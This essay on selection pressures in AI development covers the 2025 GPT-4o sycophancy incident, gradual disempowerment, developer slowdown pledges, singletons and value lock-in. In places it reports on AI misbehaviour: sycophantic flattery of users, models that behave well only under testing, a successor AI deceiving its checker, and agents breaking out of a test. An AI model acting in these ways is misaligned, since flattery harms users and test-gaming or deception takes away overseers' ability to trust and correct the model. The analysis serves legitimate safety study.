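The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in "The Selfish Machine?". They accept that AI systems meet a minimal definition of natural selection, but point out that farm animals do too. Breeders choose with a purpose and often favour docility. The more people direct the process with foresight, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Even a ruthless market might favour obedient, harmless systems, because customers want those. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger, but only if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

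Breeding can change temperament quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the tamest foxes from fur farms, and within ten generations some of their descendants wagged their tails and sought human company.

For many centuries, rice farmers in Asia weeded their fields by hand and pulled up any barnyard grass they recognised. The plants that survived looked like rice, and today one form of the weed is very hard to tell from the crop when young. Similarly, developers who discard every model that misbehaves in testing will favour models that behave well, but also models that behave well only in tests.

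A variant of the breeder's equation shows how much an unwanted trait can gain. Suppose a developer tries ten candidate models and keeps the one with the highest user ratings. Ratings depend on how helpful a model is and, with weight $k$, on how much it flatters. If the two traits vary independently with standard deviations $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_f$, the chosen model's flattery exceeds the average by

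$$\Delta f = 1.54 \times \frac{k\,\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + k^2\sigma_f^2}}$$

where 1.54 is how many standard deviations the best of ten normally lies above the mean. With both standard deviations at 1 and $k=1$, helpfulness and flattery each rise by 1.09. If the developer finds a way to halve the weight of flattery, helpfulness rises by 1.38 and flattery by 0.69. Flattery keeps growing in each round of selection until the ratings give it no credit at all.

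Boudry and Friederich are right if the people choosing AI systems can see the traits that matter, control the copying, and turn down a system that is profitable but dangerous, and if they suffer when they choose badly. They don't always suffer, because the harm may fall on others. A guard dog is gentle with its owner and bites strangers, and an army might want AI systems with the same disposition. Hendrycks's argument gets stronger as each of these conditions fails. Competition between developers most directly threatens the ability to turn down profitable but dangerous systems.

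### The model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI, the model writes responses in the last stage of training, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

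OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before launch. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave more weight to that trial than to its testers, and later called the decision wrong.

The sycophancy came from training. Rewarding some responses over others resembles selection, but nothing in training multiplied faster than anything else. The launch decision was closer to true selection, because OpenAI chose between two versions partly by how much people liked them and released the chosen one to all users. This was artificial selection, like a breeder's, and OpenAI noticed the fault within days. It could reverse the launch because it had kept the older version, much as Lenski kept frozen bacteria.

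A slower problem would be harder to catch. If a model made people slightly more dependent on it each month, the trial's results would look excellent and nobody would complain. Users can also defend a model they have grown attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company brought the older model back for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

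The episode is good evidence that selecting for approval can spread a trait that developers don't want. It is weaker evidence about competition, since OpenAI doesn't mention competitors in its account and a monopolist might have made the same mistake.

### When institutions no longer need people

Developers want to stop their models from flattering users. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Stories, songs and beliefs spread only if people like them enough to pass them on. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no formal rights.

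AI could remove the dependence a little at a time. A company that keeps human staff after machines become cheaper loses business to one that doesn't. A state that protects those jobs may end up with less revenue and a weaker army than its neighbours. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer employ many people can still lobby for laws that suit them, and governments funded by those companies have less reason to refuse. This can happen without anyone wanting it and without machines rebelling. The managers who replace their workers may be replaced later for the same reason. This outcome would be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense.

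One objection is that people would still own the companies. Pensioners live well without working, and Hanson expects humans to do the same in a world of emulations. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that property depends on courts and police, which would also rely less on people. Owners who spend part of their wealth would also fall behind organisations that reinvest everything, as impatient investors fall behind patient ones. This is harmless only while people own those organisations and can still direct them.

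The Gulf oil monarchies, which depend little on their citizens' work and give them little say in government, still pay them generously. That suggests people could lose power without becoming poor, at least while their rulers are human and have some reason to keep them content.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The objection is serious because people who lose their incomes stop buying things, and they may strike, riot or vote for a ban long before machines run everything. British textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, but mechanisation continued after the government sent in soldiers. Those workers were a small minority, though, and a government facing most of its population would be weaker unless it had also automated its police.

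*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives rather than measurements, and nobody has worked out how much of a government's concern for its citizens comes from needing them. The paper does not present the outcome as inevitable, but it says prevention is likely to require international coordination, regulation and new research. So it matters whether competing organisations can hold back when they see a danger, and AI developers faced that choice several times in 2026.

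### Racing while asking to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this change if competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, but Anthropic may also have thought that pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead.

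The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that more than 1,200 employees of several companies signed a statement in July saying that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. They agreed less about the remedy, and one Google employee who signed thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

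Amodei went further in a September essay and called for developers to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed three steps. The first gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, the second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first, which slows development the least. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators access, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the essay.

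Later that month, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to embedding evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it gains the same advantage as before and faces no penalty. It may still help if evaluators make breaches visible, because companies can then hold back as long as the others do.

Developers kept launching new products. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a cheaper Claude model, a new ChatGPT interface and a Google workplace agent, all released or announced on 7 and 8 October. These launches don't prove that the promises were empty, since a company can sell models it has already trained while delaying the next one.

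In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would slow all the leading developers and listed what his company, Anthropic, had already done voluntarily. To improve security and alignment, Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety work, but that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay.

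*Same Song, New Ticker*, a TechTrenches blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the new one. It accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic also disclosed one to investors before its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The disclosure included a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they clearly didn't treat it as a disaster.

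### Can competition reward caution?

Amodei thinks competition can also push developers in a good direction, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If skilled people prefer careful employers, selection among companies will favour the careful ones.

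The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate, so matching them doesn't justify the extra speed. He also suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they want the job.

The mechanism probably works best for practices that are easy to see and put little burden on the company, such as admitting evaluators, which OpenAI quickly promised to do. A delay is a heavier burden, especially if it recurs. A single six-week delay leaves a company six weeks behind where it would have been, unless its rivals use their better models to speed up further research. But if rivals produce a new generation every 26 weeks and a careful company always takes 32, the careful company will be a whole generation behind after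 about two years and eight months, and the gap will keep growing. A recruiting advantage is unlikely to make up for that indefinitely.

Companies could avoid the problem by slowing down together, but the law makes this difficult. Holland & Knight explain that American antitrust law may treat an agreement to slow development as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four customers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement of this kind. Smaller developers also object. A researcher at one institute, who estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders, expects an industry-wide freeze to let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. A slowdown can protect both the public and the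 leading companies' profits, so the leaders' support for one is weak evidence about their motives.

### How much time a slowdown can buy

Unless the developers trailing them cooperate, the leading AI developers can delay a dangerous capability only by the length of their lead. If the leaders would reach it in January 2028 and the followers nine months later, somebody will have it by October 2028, however much the leaders slow down.

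*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The leading company could therefore gain a few months by stopping alone, while a company that isn't in front would gain nothing. If all the American companies stopped together, they could gain 6 to 12 months. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so even the low end of his hope is at the top of that range.

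This assumes that followers advance at the same speed whatever the leaders do. But followers learn from the leaders' publications and products, and some train on the output of the leaders' models. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would probably slow down somewhat too, which would lengthen the delay. How much longer it would be depends on how much the followers rely on imitation, which outsiders can't easily measure.

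A law could remove the competitive pressure among American companies, because it would bind all of them and protect them from antitrust suits. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that federal legislation has largely stalled but that this may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. President Trump opposes a slowdown and says that only China is happy about fears about AI. A domestic law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so any delay longer than the American lead would depend on their agreement or on how much they rely on American progress.

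## Proposals for bringing selection under control

Under most restraints on competition, those who stay outside gain on those who accept the restraint, as other countries would gain on the United States if it passed a law to slow AI. Bostrom argued in 2004 that only a single power over the whole world could avoid this problem. Assadi thinks strong agreements or strong defences might also work. Other writers have since described how AI could keep one set of values in force for millions of years, which would be a disaster if the values were bad.

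### Copying without errors

Bostrom proposes remedies for two scenarios, one in which copied minds lose consciousness and one in which they lose everything they enjoy. If competition leads to either outcome by default, he thinks people have only two options, to prevent the unwanted types from arising or to change conditions so that the types they value multiply at least as fast.

An advanced society could prevent random copying errors fairly easily. Emulations could compare each copy with the original several times before running it. Engineers could encrypt the control program of a self-copying machine, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of altering it.

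To see how much redundancy helps, suppose someone keeps several copies of a file of $10^{13}$ bits, a little over a terabyte. Each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during a year, and once a year a computer resets every bit to the value that most copies have.

| Copies | Average wait for an error that the majority vote misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 12 days |
| 5 | 10,000 years |
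| 7 | 3 billion years |

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so a war or a saboteur could still destroy or alter most of them at once.

Bostrom's main objection to this option is that minds change after copying, as they grow up, learn and meet new ideas. An emulation might also install new abilities or combine its mind with rented modules, and it may be impossible to predict what the combined mind will want. To prevent all such changes, a society would have to ban personal experiments and social reform, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

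One proposal, called a safety pact, offers a partial safeguard. Before altering her mind, an emulation makes a copy of herself and gives it the power to reverse the change within a set time. This should work better for sudden changes than for gradual ones. If she makes a new copy before each small step, each copy may accept its step even though the first would have rejected the combined change.

Prevention also fails if the population already includes people who would copy themselves as fast as possible and give up leisure to do it. Bostrom is sure that some people alive today would do this, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He would therefore use prevention only as a supplement, for example by outlawing powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

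### Changing what pays

The other option is to change which types are fittest. Laws and customs already affect who can multiply, so Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would support the weak. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but it would lose the benefits where outsourcing works best. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain conscious and enjoy themselves.

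The same approach would work for play. Take again the emulation that plays for a tenth of its time, and so produces 0.9 for every 1 that its copy without play does. If a share $p$ of emulations play, and a tax at rate $\tau$ on the others pays for a subsidy to the players, both types end up with the same income when

$$\tau = 0.1p$$

If half of them play, a 5% tax is enough to leave everyone with 0.95, and a slightly higher tax lets the players multiply faster than the others. Making everyone play would reduce average output to 0.9, which is twice the loss under the 5% tax.

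Bostrom cares mainly about the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, which could grow even while their share shrinks. He doesn't want to favour these agents everywhere, since unconscious machines could be as useful to them as other species are to people.

### Why the market might fail

People who value play and consciousness could pay for them out of their own wealth, much as people today divide their money between spending and investing. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

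One risk is that powerful unconscious agents could steal property, either by seizing it in a coup or by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Existing property rights also do not cover unclaimed space.

Another is that values may leak away. Suppose 1% of eudaemonic agents' descendants lose interest in play each generation, while 0.1% of the others' descendants acquire it. Even if both types multiply equally fast, the eudaemonic share falls towards

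$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+1} \approx 9\%$$

The third is free-riding. Suppose a million people would each pay up to \$100 to ensure that eudaemonic agents survive, and a fund could achieve this for \$10 per person. If one person's \$10 changes the chance of success by only one in a million, the benefit to that person is worth a hundredth of a cent. Everyone may therefore keep the money, although all of them would prefer that everyone paid.

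These are good reasons for a government to step in, but a national government could collect taxes for such a fund. Bostrom needs a further argument to show that the government would have to be global.

### Selection between powers

According to that argument, selection would reappear between countries. A country that gives up 5% of its output for the sake of play has less to invest than a rival that doesn't. If growth is proportional to output and the rival grows by 2% a year, the country grows by 1.9%, and its size relative to the rival halves about every 700 years. In an emulation economy that doubled every month, the halving would take about 27 months. Leaders who foresaw the loss might drop the policy much earlier, so competition could remove it before selection had much effect.

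A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can adopt policies that reduce its output without being outcompeted. Bostrom's term covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, and even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic laws.

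War might eventually produce a singleton anyway. Bostrom thinks the alliances in such a war would probably include both eudaemonic agents and their competitors. If advanced minds could prove their permanent commitment to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on good terms and stay safe forever. But that alliance would itself be a singleton, and he thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

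A singleton that settled space could not police distant colonies, so Bostrom suggests building settlers who want to obey its basic laws and pass on that desire. It could delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. The reliability would have to be extremely high, because even one ship's crew that rejected the laws might multiply beyond the singleton's reach.

Bostrom's argument covers only policies that are a disadvantage in competition. A country whose people play more might attract skilled migrants or have better ideas, and then it would not need a singleton's protection. His conclusion also assumes that rivals can turn a small advantage into control over others. Whether they can depends on how easy it is to defend territory.

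### World government, agreements or defence

According to Assadi, a world government, strong agreements among several powers, or defence could prevent an evolutionary future. Bostrom counts a stable alliance as a singleton, so he and Assadi differ mainly about defence.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to forbid practices that are profitable but unwanted. Political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, which suggests that a world government may come, but no state has ever ruled the world. Countries might also voluntarily cede power to international bodies, which at present can offer or withhold benefits but mostly can't compel anyone.

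Conquest is the other route. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That would require a much larger change, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth starting from 15% would lead to about 76%. Military power can also give a country far more influence than its economic size would suggest, as North Korea's nuclear weapons and artillery do even though its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's.

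Agreements can work without a central authority, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one spot each day, and watched one another for cheating. Countries have also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. However, a secret weapons programme may be very hard to detect compared with a fishing boat in the wrong place.

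Assadi's example of defence is the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean. The sea allowed the most isolated islanders to remain foragers however many people farmed elsewhere, but only until farming peoples had ships good enough to reach them. The few who still live apart depend partly on the restraint of a stronger power, the Indian government, which forbids outsiders to approach them.

Space might provide more lasting protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. If Shulman's settlers, who expand first and enjoy their stars later, were willing to wait that long, they would then be safe.

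### Why rivals fail to agree

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational leaders ever fight, since a war destroys things that both sides could have kept. Assadi uses Fearon's answer to explain why agreements to limit competition are so difficult.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both prefer any settlement that gives the first country between 50 and 70.

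They may still fight if they disagree about the odds. If the first country puts its chance of winning at 80% and the second puts its own at 60%, they expect 70 and 50 from war. No division of 100 can give both that much. Sharing information would help, but it can weaken the side that shares it. A country that proves its nuclear missiles would survive an attack may reveal where they are. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let countries prove such facts without disclosing anything else, and that reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader is bluffing.

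The second obstacle is that a country may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose the countries agree on the odds and divide the territory 60–40, but the extra land raises the first country's chance in a later war to 75%. It can then demand a new division of 75–25. The second country foresees this and prefers to fight now, because war is worth 30 to it and the future division only 25.

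Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement. They might also jointly build machines to enforce it, which Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman call treaty bots. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. A 2015 programming contest invited people to hide a fault in software for inspecting nuclear weapons due for dismantling. The winning program looked innocent, but could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

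Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts that this would be easy for systems like today's, because even the system itself may not understand what its billions of weights do. Better technology may also help people deceive one another, so he thinks it is too early to assume that it will favor transparency over deception.

Agreement would be easier if people wanted the same things. Greater wealth might make fighting over resources less attractive, and better evidence or moral argument might bring people's values closer. Assadi considers these changes possible but does not rely on them.

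### A 34% lower bound

Assadi turns his three conditions into a minimum probability. Let $G$ stand for a world government, $C$ for strong coordination between powers and $D$ for a strong defensive advantage, and let a bar mean that the condition fails. The probability of an evolutionary future, $E$, is then

$$P(E) \ge P(\bar G) \times P(\bar C \mid \bar G) \times P(\bar D \mid \bar G, \bar C)$$

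The vertical line means "given that". He gives no estimates of his own. If each condition has a 70% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the minimum probability is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. The true probability could be higher, because a world government could exist and still not control competition.

If the three probabilities are equal, each would have to be under 22% for the minimum to fall below 1%. Someone could also reach 1% by being almost certain that one particular condition will hold. Assadi therefore thinks that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs.

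The formula assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, which is doubtful. Conditions might keep changing too fast for selection to catch up, or children might depart from their parents' values too often for small advantages to accumulate. Competition might also produce an outcome that most people would have chosen anyway. If the failure of all three conditions leads to an evolutionary future only half the time, the probability falls from 34% to 17%. Assadi adds that it should be even lower if humanity may go extinct or lose control to AI first. A 20% chance of that would reduce the 17% to about 14%.

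Evolutionary futures can be good or bad. Dafoe calls the bad case value erosion, the permanent loss of much of what the future could have been worth because of competitive pressure. People in such a future might live pleasant lives and still have lost most of what was possible. Assadi thinks the risk is plausible because what is fittest need not be what is best. He is less sure that anyone can do much about it, since competition strong enough to override what leaders want may also be too strong for them to stop.

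### How AI could keep values fixed

The three conditions would have to last, and past governments and treaties have rarely lasted. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better, could change this by allowing values or institutions to become fixed for a very long time. Forethought, a research organisation, dates the paper to October 2022.

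In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution. The power would write the constitution and train an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it. The AGI would control the police and the army, and would have the means to stop anyone from building machines that would disobey the constitution. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places and, as later systems changed, reload the original to check whether they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

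Reloading the original partly answers Bostrom's objection that exact copying can't stop minds from changing as they learn. But the original might not understand a world very different from the one it was trained in, and a much more capable successor might deceive it. The method also depends on first giving an AGI the intended goals, which developers whose agents broke out of a test in July 2026 can't yet do reliably.

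Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify the goals of the other's military and police machines. That would solve the commitment problem, but it requires the kind of trust in shared software that the programming contest cast doubt on.

MacAskill describes other developments that could remove the usual causes of political and moral change:

| Why values and regimes change now | What might prevent it |
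|---|---|
| Leaders die | Emulation, or medicine that stops ageing |
| Children disagree with their parents | Designing the preferences of new minds |
| People change their own minds | Altering oneself so that a belief can't change |
| Inventions upset the existing order | Running out of important things to invent |
| Rivals conquer or outgrow the regime | One dominant power, or star systems that are easy to defend |

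A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines rulers who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The rulers would have to become safer faster than new dangers appear, so that the chance of failure falls with each period. If each period had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have only about a 6% chance of completing the 27 periods it needs to last a billion years. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved each period, the regime would have an 81% chance.

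MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control. This is a judgement, with no comparable record to check it against. Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called this one of the weakest parts of his case and admitted that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* treats the mechanisms more carefully, but we can't infer how likely lock-in is from a detailed account of how it could work.

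### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

Whoever had the power to stop selection could also stop any opposition. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could become a permanent worldwide tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" that such a regime would be more stable than past ones, because nobody could see a better way of life abroad. It could also let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival. Its rulers could therefore avoid all change, which is much easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

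MacAskill adds that a future dictator might not need surveillance, because he could design subjects who sincerely supported him. People who seize that much power are also more likely than average to be cruel or ruthless. A dictator would never have to answer an argument he disliked, so he would have little reason to reconsider his views.

Well-meaning rulers could also do great harm by fixing their values forever. If the leading governments of 1700 had been able to do so, slavery and hereditary monarchy might have become permanent. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science often advances because older scientists die, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. Parents who could design their children's values might end that kind of moral progress even without a dictator.

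A constitution could include a procedure for changing itself. An easy procedure would let later generations abandon what the constitution was supposed to protect, while a difficult one would make mistakes in the original text hard to correct. No design avoids this trade-off completely, though a constitution might protect only a few basic rights and leave everything else open to change.

### Rivals inside and outside

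A singleton would still contain ministries, parties, companies and ambitious people. Suppose one ministry puts all its effort into its work, while another spends a tenth on getting a bigger budget. If the second grows faster and trains new officials in its habits, selection will favour such ministries even though the state has no outside enemies. Bostrom recognises that a singleton would have to regulate its own internal competition; the people doing so would themselves have competed for their positions.

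Assadi reports a different difficulty, which Finnveden pointed out to him. Competition would return each time a civilisation met one from another planet. A singleton that had chosen play over growth might then face a stronger rival. Nobody knows how likely such a meeting is. MacAskill guesses that if all life on Earth died out, aliens would have about a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the universe. A singleton could prepare by expanding first and relaxing later, but it might have to postpone much of what it was created to protect.

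### Hanson's case against control

Hanson sees the suppression of competition as the greater danger. He argues that software, legal systems and firms, like organisms, tend to decay as they get older and more complicated. This matters less when new ones can replace them. A world government would have no competitor to replace it, so it might keep getting worse. His worry about cultural drift also counts against a world government, which could further reduce the variety of cultures that selection needs.

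He doesn't object to controlling selection in principle, but he thinks people are very far from being able to coordinate well enough to do it through a world government, and even further from building a superintelligent machine that would do it well. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* he adds that anyone who tries to shape the distant future should expect rivals with other plans to interfere. He suggests that people may have more influence by joining an existing alliance than by acting alone. An attempt to create a singleton would face the same rivals, and the alliance best placed to create one might mainly want to keep its own power.

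Firms and software often decay, but they are only loosely comparable to a world government, which could let companies, cities and regions compete and replace the ones that failed. It would still have trouble replacing itself. Hanson's alternative is to accept that selection will continue and adapt to it, but people who change whatever reduces their fitness may have many descendants who care about none of the things they cared about.

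The two dangers also differ in how easily people could reverse them. A competitive world can still form a government later, provided that competition hasn't already changed what people want, while an entrenched government may never allow competition again. This difference favours narrow agreements with an end date over a permanent world government, and Assadi also suggests that agreements may be more promising. It is a good reason to wait if selection takes thousands of years, as it usually does among humans, but emulations that doubled every week might leave only months to decide.
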